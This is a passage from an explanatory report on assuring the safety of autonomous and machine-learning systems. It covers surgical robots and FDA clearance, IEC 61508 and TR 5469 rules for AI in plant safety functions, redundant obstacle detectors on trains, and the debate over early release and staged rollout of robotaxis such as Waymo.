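| 3, conditional autonomy | Prepares a plan for the individual patient and carries it out | Approves the plan and supervises | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint implants |
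| 4, high autonomy | Performs a complete procedure | Seldom intervenes | 0 | None |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates alone | Takes no part | 0 | None |

Experts disagree about which level some machines belong to. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine itself removes the tissue once the surgeon has approved the settings. SRT-H is also hard to place because it chooses its next action from live images, which a bone-milling robot does not do, but performs only one part of an operation.

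How a robot decides where to cut affects safety more than its level of autonomy does. Bone is rigid, so engineers can line it up with a scan and check the tool against a fixed boundary. A gallbladder changes shape when the robot pulls on it, so a boundary drawn beforehand soon becomes inaccurate. Lee and colleagues also caution that risk depends on the procedure. One of the three robots at level 3 harvests hair follicles for transplants, and its mistakes are likely to matter less than those of a level 1 robot operating near a major artery.

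### Clearance by comparison

The FDA treats all 49 robots as moderate-risk devices. Of these, 44 entered the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows, usually without a clinical trial, that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The other five had no suitable predecessor and used the De Novo pathway, in which the FDA assesses the risk of a new type of device. Later manufacturers can then compare their own devices with that one. The strictest pathway, premarket approval, is for high-risk devices, and some experts expect the FDA to require it for robots at levels 4 and 5.

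Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. Comparison with an older device is a reasonable basis for clearing a remote-controlled robot, because the surgeon makes the decisions and the robot has to move as directed. In a system like SRT-H, the network's decisions are new and are the main source of risk, and bench tests of the arms and instruments would not cover them.

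Comparing each new device with an earlier one can also let large changes through in small steps, which Lee and colleagues call predicate creep. Suppose assessors are 99 percent confident that each new device is at least as safe as the one before. After ten generations, if the doubts are independent, they can be only about 90 percent confident that none was less safe than its predecessor.

Lee and colleagues found only two robots whose FDA submissions reported machine learning, which helped to match the patient's position to scans, move the camera or take measurements. Three more manufacturers advertised machine learning that did not appear in the FDA's summaries of their devices. None of the cleared machine learning functions resembles a network that decides where to cut, so the maker of such a system would have trouble finding a cleared device to compare it with.

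### Agreeing on updates in advance

A manufacturer that collects data from more operations will want to retrain its network. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the manufacturer can get permission for planned updates when it first applies. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application (Ballard Spahr, *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*).

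For a gallbladder robot, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new camera, provided the new version does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test cases. Because the manufacturer sets the test in the plan before the new version exists, it cannot choose a test to suit the result. Teaching the robot to remove an appendix would be a new use and need its own application.

The protection depends on how demanding that test is. A network that makes no errors in a hundred cases could still have a true error rate of 3 percent. If developers reuse the same cases for every update, they may gradually tune the network to those cases, and the score will then overstate how well the network does on new patients.

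### Why insulin pumps came first

The FDA has approved medical devices that act on the body without a person approving each action. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes too little insulin to control blood sugar. An automated insulin delivery system measures glucose through a sensor under the skin, typically every five minutes, and a controller adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. The first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, received premarket approval in September 2016. It was a hybrid system because users still had to enter their meals.

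In Medtronic's main trial, 124 people used the system for about three months. Over roughly 12,400 days of use, nobody had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. By the 3/*t* rule, this supports a rate below about one such event in 11 years of use. That is a modest guarantee for someone who will wear a pump for decades, but the evidence comes mostly from everyday use at home.

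Several features made the task easier than surgery. The controller relies mainly on one measurement, blood sugar, and adjusts only the insulin dose, which designers can cap. Blood sugar usually changes over many minutes, so an alarm can give the user time to respond. If the sensor fails, the pump can return to a preset rate. If blood sugar falls too low, the user can eat sugar. A sensor that reads too high can still cause an overdose, and nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, but the cap limits the size of the overdose.

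The 670G also used a conventional control formula, which engineers can analyse much more easily than a neural network. Its approval therefore sets a precedent for closed-loop control of the body, but not for learned control. SRT-H has to interpret images, move two instruments through soft tissue, and close its scissors, which takes only a moment.

Krieger expects surgical robots to gain autonomy first in tasks such as suction and holding tissue, and says the FDA has already cleared a camera that follows the operation by itself. A surgeon can quickly correct a badly aimed camera. Holding tissue is riskier because a robot that pulls too hard can tear it, but designers could cap the force, as they cap an insulin dose, if the robot can measure it. Nordqvist reports that the da Vinci 5 received European clearance for force feedback in September 2026, though so far the feedback is for the surgeon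 at the console.

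## Industrial plants, reactors and trains under the IEC 61508 rules

Designers of an insulin pump can cap the dose whatever its controller calculates. Chemical plants, power stations and railways use the same idea on a larger scale, with one system to run the process and a separate, simpler one to stop, or "trip", it if a measurement reaches a limit. IEC 61508 is the general standard for the second system, and many industries have adapted it to their own equipment. Its term for each protective action, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, is "safety function".

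*Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university textbook chapter by Lundteigen, uses a gas detector as an example. The low alarm must sound by the time the gas reaches 20 percent of the lowest concentration that can burn. The detector should respond within 5 seconds, and the alarm should reach the operators within 2 seconds of the reading crossing the limit. The function must meet SIL 2, so it must fail less than 1 percent of the times it is needed. An engineer can check all these numbers, and a simple comparison is enough to trigger the alarm. Machine learning is more useful where no simple rule exists, such as in forecasting where the gas will drift.

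### An entry that many engineers read as a ban

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part lists techniques in tables and rates each one for every SIL. Lundteigen explains that developers must justify leaving out a "highly recommended" technique or using a "not recommended" one. One row is headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, this row rates AI as not recommended at every level above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

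The row's wording, "not recommended", leaves room for a justified exception, so it is weaker than Lundteigen's statement that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. The row's heading also covers only AI used to correct faults, not a network that recognises obstacles, although Analog Devices applies the row to AI in general. The standard's overview of techniques is more favourable to AI. A passage quoted by Analog Devices suggests that AI could efficiently support supervisory actions in "diverse channels", which are parallel channels built in different ways.

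Deleting the row would not make a neural network easy to certify. The standard also calls for safety software to be simple, understandable and predictable, and Lundteigen doubts that trained systems can be. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that even strict use of the recommended techniques would not be enough, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. The IET, a British engineering institution, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). It wants developers to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments, but says there are no generally agreed norms for good practice yet.

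### Sorting AI by technology and by role

In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on AI in safety functions. It offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report sorts AI components into three technology classes:

- Engineers can develop and review a class I component using existing safety standards.
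- For class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- For class III, nobody knows a set of methods that would do so.

It also sorts them by their role, which it calls the usage level. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions | A network that decides when to trip the plant |
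| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A program that checks the safety system's sensors for faults |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A tool that generates the trip logic by itself |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the plant has to trip |
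| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A program on an isolated computer that predicts fuel bills |

At level D, existing risk-reduction methods are sufficient for all three classes, and the AI may keep learning while in use. At every other level, developers must finish training the AI before it is put into use. At those levels, a class II component must also meet extra requirements, and there is no known way to get a class III component approved.

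Engineers may first reach the two B levels, which are easy to overlook. Lundteigen notes that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, helped with the chapter's table of sample safety requirements. An engineer who drafted a real plant's requirements that way would be using AI to develop a safety system, and a wrong pressure limit in the draft could end up in conventional trip software.

One network can contain parts from different classes. TR 5469 puts the ordinary software libraries that carry out the arithmetic in class I, and says that the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III. The distinction between classes II and III matters most because it determines whether a model can be used in a safety function. It depends on whether the additional methods are good enough, so a manufacturer and an assessor could put the same network in different classes. Class II is easier to justify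 for a small network with a few measured inputs, like those for ACAS Xu, than for an image recogniser, because researchers can prove more about the small network.

### A new edition that depends on an unfinished document

Voting on the final draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

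The new edition deals with AI mainly through the classes in TR 5469. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the draft scope of the first part, under which the standard will cover class I software, and class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It will not cover class III software, though engineers may still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. This rule is more useful than the old entry because it depends on what engineers can show about a component, not on whether someone calls it AI.

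The future of the "not recommended" entry is less clear. TR 5469 described it as under review. The 2025 draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), limits all requirements on AI to references to outside guidance. Taken literally, that leaves no place for the entry. However, IEC's (2026) list of the main changes in the final version does not mention AI.

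TS 22440 will turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Another part will contain worked examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the examples on 11 April 2026, and the specification was still in development in October. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, developers will be allowed to use class II components only under requirements that are not yet final.

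### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

Plants can avoid much of this difficulty by using a learned component for advice and leaving the trip to conventional equipment. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents such a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen is invisible and odorless, and it can burn once it makes up 4 percent of the air. Ordinary sensors show only the current concentration. A detailed physical simulation could predict how a leak will spread, but it takes hours, and operators have to decide within minutes.

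The AI system first uses several small neural networks to estimate the size of the leak from early sensor readings. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then forecasts the gas concentration over the next time steps, with a margin of uncertainty for each forecast. Operators see a map of the expected gas cloud and can take preventive action. If the gas still reaches the flammable limit, a conventional logic unit closes the valves and stops the pumps, regardless of the AI's forecast.

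Other components check the AI. One rejects sensor data with the wrong format or an impossible value, and another looks for inputs unlike the training data. If either fails, the operators may act unnecessarily, but the emergency shutdown still works.

Flehmig and colleagues tested the models on recorded hydrogen releases in a rectangular channel because they knew of no open dataset from a ship. The average error in the predicted concentration was about 0.018, while the sensor precision was 0.01. If these figures are fractions of the air by volume, the error is 1.8 percentage points, almost half of the 4 percent concentration at which hydrogen can burn. The average covers the whole range of concentrations, so the error near 4 percent may be smaller. Still, a forecast with an error of that size would be a poor basis for deciding that no shutdown is needed, though it is a reason to look more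 closely at a leak.

The shutdown system and the AI can share sensors. Separate software protects the shutdown system from errors in the AI, but a sensor that reads too low would give both a wrong value.

Flehmig and colleagues assign their system to usage level D. This is debatable because the forecast is meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. At level C, the models could not keep learning during use, and any class II model would have to meet extra requirements. The choice of level matters because operators might use the forecast to delay action as well as to act sooner. If it predicts that the cloud will stay thin, they might wait, and the emergency shutdown would then have to deal with leaks that they would otherwise have stopped earlier.

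### When a controller makes the trip system work harder

A learned controller that adjusts pumps and valves itself can have a larger effect. If the process reaches its trip limit *d* times a year and the trip fails when needed with probability *p*, the expected number of accidents per year is *d* × *p*.

Suppose a conventional controller cools a chemical reactor, and the reactor overheats enough to need a trip once in ten years. If the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, an accident will happen about once in 10,000 years. A learned controller then replaces the conventional one and saves electricity by letting the temperature rise closer to the limit. If the reactor now needs a trip once a year, an accident will happen about once in 1,000 years, even though nobody has changed the trip system. If it needs a trip more than once a year, engineers must grade the trip system under IEC 61508 by failures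 per hour instead of failures per demand, so they also have to redo their original assessment.

A learned controller could instead make the plant safer by keeping the temperature steadier. Operators can count trips to find out whether it has made the plant more or less safe. In this example, a tenfold rise in demands on the safety system would probably show within a few years, long before an accident. Operators can also restrict the temperatures that the controller may choose, which is one of the safeguards TR 5469 describes.

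The same controller would be much less dangerous in a data centre, where overheating mainly costs money by damaging equipment and interrupting service. Operators can also fall back on the conventional controller, so cooling a data centre is a good early use of learned control. A good record there would show that the controller saves energy, but it would be little evidence of how the controller would perform in a reactor, where the process can heat itself faster than the cooling can respond.

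### Rules for reactors and railways

A report on AI in nuclear facilities (IEC, 2023) proposes a structure for future AI standards and gives an example of autonomy levels based on those for cars. A separate trip protects a nuclear reactor less fully than it protects most plants, because a reactor still needs cooling after a shutdown. A learned program that controlled the cooling pumps could therefore cause harm even after the trip had worked. Its designers would need a separate way to keep the pumps running.

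Railways have their own standards based on SILs. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the Copenhagen Metro as an example. Setting safe routes and controlling train speed are SIL 4 functions there, and managing the train doors is SIL 3. A SIL 4 function may fail dangerously no more than about once in 11,000 years. The paper says AI is not currently used where such levels are required, because developers typically aim for 80 to 99 percent accuracy in their models.

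The paper compares a share of cases with a rate per hour, as the National Academies did with 97 percent and 10⁻⁹. If a detector misses 1 percent of dangerous obstacles on a line where one appears every 10,000 hours, it fails dangerously about once in a million hours. That rate is within the range for SIL 1 but a hundred times too high for SIL 4, so the paper's conclusion holds for the strictest functions.

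Europe's standard for railway software, EN 50716, also has a table that rates techniques, with a row for AI and machine learning. For software at "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1, the table makes no recommendation for or against them. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment that would acknowledge the potential of AI where safety is not critical, give examples, and clarify that the table does not strictly apply to support tools. The amendment would make it easier to use AI in maintenance or software testing, but not to use it to control the brakes.

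### Two obstacle detectors on a driverless train

A train driver watches the track for people, vehicles and fallen trees. On a line without fences, a driverless train has to detect them itself. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop. At that distance, a standing adult would be about 14 pixels tall in the image from a camera that captures 200 pixels per degree. The train cannot steer around the person, so late detection often cannot prevent a collision.

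Since no recogniser is perfect at that range, designers may fit two. Suppose that each detector misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous obstacles, and that the train brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both detectors will miss the same obstacle once in a million cases. Now suppose that 5 percent of misses have a cause that affects both, such as thick fog or a type of obstacle missing from the training images. Let *m* be the probability that one detector misses an obstacle and *β* the share of misses with a common cause. The probability that both miss is approximately

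*βm* + ((1 − *β*)*m*)².

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000, and the second is only about 0.09 in 100,000. Together the detectors miss about 1 in 20,000 obstacles, 50 times as many as they would if their misses were independent.

The table applies the same assumptions to other arrangements. It assumes that a common cause affects every detector on the train.

| Detectors and braking rule | Missed obstacles if misses are independent | Missed obstacles if 5 percent have a common cause |
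|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, brake if either detects | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two, brake only if both detect | 1 in 500 | 1 in 510 |
| Three, brake if any detects | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three, brake if at least two detect | 3 in 1 million | 1 in 19,000 |

Once the calculation includes a common cause of failure, the third detector barely reduces the number of missed obstacles. It can still be worth fitting, because requiring at least two of the three detectors to agree before the train brakes prevents most false alarms. If the train brakes whenever either of two detectors reports an obstacle, it will respond to the false alarms of both, and sudden braking can injure standing passengers.

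More accurate detectors may not help much either. If developers eliminated nine-tenths of each detector's independent misses but none of the shared ones, each detector would miss only about 1 obstacle in 7,000. That would look like a large improvement in tests of single detectors, but the pair would still miss 1 in 20,000. To improve on that, the developers would have to reduce the shared misses. TR 5469 advises them to consider differences in the training data as well as in the algorithms and hardware. Two networks with different designs but the same training photographs may both fail to recognise a person lying across the rails. Adding a radar would help in fog, but only if it could distinguish a person from the metal track at that range.

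Whether 1 in 20,000 is good enough depends on how often dangerous obstacles appear. If one appears every 10,000 hours, the pair fails about 5 times in a billion hours, which is within the SIL 4 range. On a line with many crossings, where one appears every 1,000 hours, the pair fails ten times as often and reaches only SIL 3. These figures cover only missed obstacles, and a real assessment would also include computer and brake failures.

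IEC 61508 also limits how low a failure probability a manufacturer may claim. The 2025 draft sets a lower limit of 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) on the target probability that a single safety system fails on demand, and notes that a single system may contain several channels. It describes this limit as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. A manufacturer who treated two detectors as one safety system therefore could not claim the 1 in a million failure probability implied by the detectors failing independently, however well each one did in tests.

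Tests can reveal a large common cause much sooner than they can show independence. By the 3/*n* rule, 60,000 varied encounters without a joint miss would rule out a rate as high as 1 in 20,000 with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take 3 million encounters. Developers can find shared misses faster by staging encounters in fog, low sun and heavy rain, as long as they weight the results by how common those conditions are on the line.

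## Whether waiting for stronger evidence saves or costs lives

A railway may need 3 million encounters to show that two obstacle detectors rarely fail together, and a robotaxi company needs hundreds of millions of miles to measure its cars' death rate. While developers gather this evidence, people keep dying in accidents that the machines might prevent. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and human error causes over 90 percent of crashes, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), which estimates how many lives would be lost by waiting.

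### The case for early release

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without automated cars. The user chooses how fast the automated cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether older ones can be upgraded, how much people drive, and how much ordinary cars improve, because the model does not predict these.

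RAND illustrates the argument with two scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10 percent safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year in which the cars are about 90 percent safer | 2035 | 2040 or before |
| Year in which they drive 80 percent of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

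The argument for early release is that human drivers kill so many people that even a slightly safer car saves lives at once. Driving also gives developers data with which to improve the software, so early release makes the cars much safer sooner. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that in nearly all of them in the short term, and in all of them in the long term, releasing cars that were 10 percent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for cars that were 75 or 90 percent safer.

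Nearly all the benefit of early release comes from having very safe cars in wide use sooner, and very little comes from the initial 10 percent safety advantage. If automated cars drive 5 percent of all miles and are 10 percent safer than human drivers, they prevent 0.5 percent of deaths, or about 185 a year at the 2016 level. If they drive 80 percent of miles and are 90 percent safer, they prevent 72 percent, or about 27,000 a year. Even if the first cars were 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers, early release could still save far more lives than waiting by 2070, provided the later improvement and uptake followed.

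RAND's result is most sensitive to its assumptions about how quickly the cars improve before they are sold and how quickly people adopt them. In the late scenario, developers make the cars nearly perfect by 2040 without selling any, only five years later than in the early scenario. Much of the remaining difference in deaths arises because buyers take decades to switch. If people adopted a proven car faster than RAND assumed, waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths.

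The 20-year delay between the two scenarios leads to 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. The blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* gives a similar figure of 10,000 to 20,000 American deaths for a one-year delay. Both figures assume that most drivers eventually switch to a much safer car.

The argument that delay leads to deaths is also much weaker outside road transport. Commercial flying is already so safe that a learned flight controller could save few passengers even if it never failed. A humanoid robot in a warehouse mainly saves labour. Most of what is lost by waiting in these fields is money or convenience.

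### Whether the first cars are really safer

A 10 percent safety advantage is hard to distinguish from no advantage. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate per mile of its safest. Suppose human drivers drive 40 percent of their miles on the safest type and 60 percent on the most dangerous, while an automated car splits its miles evenly. If the car is as safe as a human on each type, its overall death rate will still be 12 percent lower.

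Better safety equipment can also hide the added risk from an automation feature. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of one such feature whose early users crashed an estimated 11 percent more often with it on than with it off. The cars still did much better than the average American vehicle, which lacked comparable safety equipment such as automatic emergency braking.

A lenient safety threshold needs more evidence than a strict one. According to RAND's mileage study, showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths would take several times the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20 percent reduction. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety.

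Waymo's record is the best reply, because its advantage is too large for such errors to explain easily. Its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and if deaths fell as much as injuries, Waymo would meet RAND's 75 percent threshold. But Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that several independent researchers were unconvinced. One of them calculated that Waymo's cars, which had driven 127 million miles at the time, had been in two fatal crashes, or about one per 64 million miles. American drivers average one death per 80 million miles.

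The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects that this compares two different things. Fatal crashes usually involve several vehicles, and human-driven vehicles are involved in one about once every 56 million miles. Koopman divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, which makes Waymo's share 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles. Depending on the counting method, the same two crashes can therefore make Waymo look worse than human drivers or more than three times as safe. The Argument concludes that deaths were too rare to settle the question, but that the injury and airbag data are enough to show Waymo's cars are safer. Its writer discloses that their wife works for Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo.

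The Argument is right about injuries over the miles driven so far. Zipper's sources have a better case about the future, since new software can make a safe car dangerous. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Zipper also notes that cheap, comfortable rides could increase total driving. If cars are 10 percent safer per mile, an 11 percent increase in driving cancels the gain, but if they are 82 percent safer, driving would have to grow to more than five times its current level. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passenger. With two vehicle miles for every passenger mile, cars that are 82 percent safer per vehicle mile would still have 64 percent fewer injury crashes per passenger mile.

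Measures other than driverless cars could also save lives. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) argues that advocates present driverless cars as the only solution to road deaths and distract from alternatives. The Argument answers that a city can build protected bike lanes and install speed cameras while also allowing robotaxis, which cost taxpayers nothing.

### Shared faults, bystanders and backlash

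Koopman and Widen also worry about failures shared by a whole fleet, like those behind Waymo's recalls. They warn that a bad update, a power cut or an overloaded mobile network could cause many severe crashes at once. Supporters of early release can reply that one update also repairs every car. The harm done before that repair depends on how many cars have the fault and how long the company takes to notice it, so keeping the fleet small limits the harm.

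Pedestrians bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that society might reject a fall in total deaths if more cyclists died. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They also describe a transfer of risk over time, in which people on the road today face the danger and later road users get most of the benefit. In RAND's early scenario, most of the people saved are on the road decades after release.

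Human drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent, so requiring everyone's consent would rule out ordinary cars as well. A more workable demand, which Koopman and Widen take from a European Commission report, is that no group of road users should face more danger than before. Waymo's injury data show that its cars meet this demand for pedestrians and cyclists, with injury crashes down 92 percent for pedestrians and 86 percent for cyclists. Nobody outside the company can check whether the cars also meet it for children at school buses.

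A visible failure could also set the technology back. Kalra says a major backlash "could grind the industry to a halt", perhaps leading to the greatest loss of life of all. She therefore thinks the right safety threshold is "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband co-founded a company that develops automated vehicles, and says this did not influence the research.

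RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose a backlash after early release would reduce the number of lives saved from 1.1 million to zero. Early release would still save more lives on average than waiting 20 years, unless the chance of a backlash was above 47 percent. But a one-year delay would save only about 26,000 fewer lives, or 2.4 percent of 1.1 million, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a permanent backlash by more than 2.4 percentage points. Fear of a backlash is therefore a poor reason to wait for decades, but it can justify a delay of months or a year to fix a known weakness.

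So far, backlashes have been less severe than this, and Waymo kept expanding after California suspended Cruise's permits.

### Why adoption is slow anyway

Developers may have less choice about speed than the argument over waiting suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through society. They argue that safety limits the speed of the last two steps wherever errors have serious consequences. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also contrast AlphaZero, which mastered board games within hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. A game program can lose millions of games without hurting anyone, while developers of self-driving cars had to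 make each round of road driving safe enough before they could expand the next.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while hospitals were still cautious about official prediction tools. It also argues that future AI systems might need far less experience than today's, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

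Doctors are an exception to slow adoption, but they can ignore a chatbot's answer, and the chatbot does not control any equipment. A system that learned to drive in 20 hours would take less time to develop, but it would still need as many test miles as any other to show a low death rate. Examiners can license a teenager after a short test because society has a century of experience with how human drivers behave once licensed. The AI Futures Project itself expects more barriers in industry, where companies have to build robots and refit factories. *ai is not normal technology*, a blog post by another critic, accepts that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow.

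### Informing the public instead of asking for trust

Public reactions in 2025 and 2026 depended partly on who was taking the risk. Zipper reports that many San Francisco residents seemed willing to pay more for a Waymo than for a ride with a human driver, but this is little evidence of what pedestrians think. The school districts that asked Waymo to keep its cars away at school travel times were acting for pupils who had not chosen to be near the cars.

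Average safety may not be enough to win those people over. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that stories about blocked fire engines and passed school buses easily outweigh statistics. In a 2018 survey cited by Koopman and Widen, people seemed to find a car tolerable if it was four to five times as safe as a human driver, but broadly acceptable only if it was about a hundred times as safe. Waymo's injury record, at 5.6 times, is just above the tolerable level.

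The National Academies explicitly decline to urge the public to trust safety-critical systems that use machine learning, although companies might campaign to increase that trust. They want people to learn about the risks as well as the benefits. They recommend that manufacturers demonstrate safety before broad use, and that an independent, publicly funded body collect reports of crashes and near misses and publish its analysis, as testers already publish crash-test results.

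Such a body would fill a gap. The journalist Timothy Lee told The Argument that nobody outside Waymo has done some of the analyses its researchers publish, though he said Waymo is not withholding any obvious crash data. Outsiders also lack information on how much remote staff help the cars, which Missy Cummings of George Mason University says they need.

An informed passenger can decide whether to get in, but a pedestrian has no such choice. The National Academies therefore also want something like the review boards that oversee medical research on people. A board would examine a company's plan before the trial and again as the plan changed. It could not obtain every pedestrian's consent, but it could reject a plan that exposed pedestrians to unnecessary risk.

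### The arithmetic of a staged rollout

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that self-driving cars have a low death rate, so some of the evidence has to come from public use, however long a company waits. In a staged rollout, the company expands public use in steps, and each step depends on the results of the one before.

The 3/*t* rule also bounds the number of failures to expect in the next stage of deployment. If a system has run for *t* hours without a failure and then runs for another *t* hours, the expected number of failures in the second period is at most 3/*t* × *t* = 3, using the rule's 95 percent bound. This limit is the same whether *t* is a thousand hours or a billion. If the next stage is *k* times as long as the record so far, the limit is 3*k*.

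Suppose a company has driven 1 million miles without seriously injuring anyone. The upper bound on the number of serious crashes it should expect is three if it drives another million miles, and 300 if it expands at once to 100 million.

Stopping after the first serious crash reduces the harm further. If the company notices the crash immediately, the fleet causes only one before it stops, however dangerous the car is. But some faults take weeks to notice. Over four weeks, at the bound of three crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would cause another 24 crashes, while one that drives 50,000 miles a week would cause fewer than one. Each stage therefore needs a limit on fleet size as well as total distance.

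Even an excellent self-driving car will eventually seriously injure someone, so later stages have to compare its rate of such crashes with that of human drivers. In Waymo's areas, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, or about three in 14 million miles. Once a company has driven 14 million miles without such a crash, driving another 14 million should cause no more of them than the human driving it replaces, even if the true crash rate is at the upper bound. Before that point, the company may be exposing people to extra risk to gather evidence.

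Whether up to three failures are tolerable depends on what one failure does.

| System | One failure | Can a stage risk up to three? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot behind a barrier | A dropped part | Yes |
| Robotaxi in slow traffic | A dented door | Yes, if the company pays for the damage |
| Robotaxi at higher speed | A serious injury or death | Only if other evidence suggests a rate well below the bound, or the record is already long enough |
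| Surgical robot | An injury that the surgeon may be able to repair | Only in a trial, with the patient's consent and a surgeon ready to take over |
| Flight control in an airliner | The loss of everyone on board | No |

Staged deployment can safely reveal failures only if each one does little harm and people notice it before many more follow. Three failures of an airliner carrying 150 people could kill 450, so its makers need strong evidence from analysis, design and testing before the first passenger flight. They can use staged service only to check that evidence. The same is true of a reactor's emergency cooling.

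The rule assumes that the software and conditions stay the same, so a company entering a new city with new software should start again with a small fleet, even if its total mileage is large.

Expanding in stages can be fast. Waymo's total distance more than doubled in nine months, from 127 million miles in September 2025 to 271 million in June 2026. At that pace, a company could go from 1 million miles to 275 million in about six years. Even 275 million miles is less than a hundredth of a percent of the roughly 3.2 trillion that Americans drive each year, so those miles could save hardly any lives directly, however safe the cars were. The harm from expanding in stages comes from delaying widespread use, which by RAND's figures could mean as many as 26,000 additional deaths for each year of delay.
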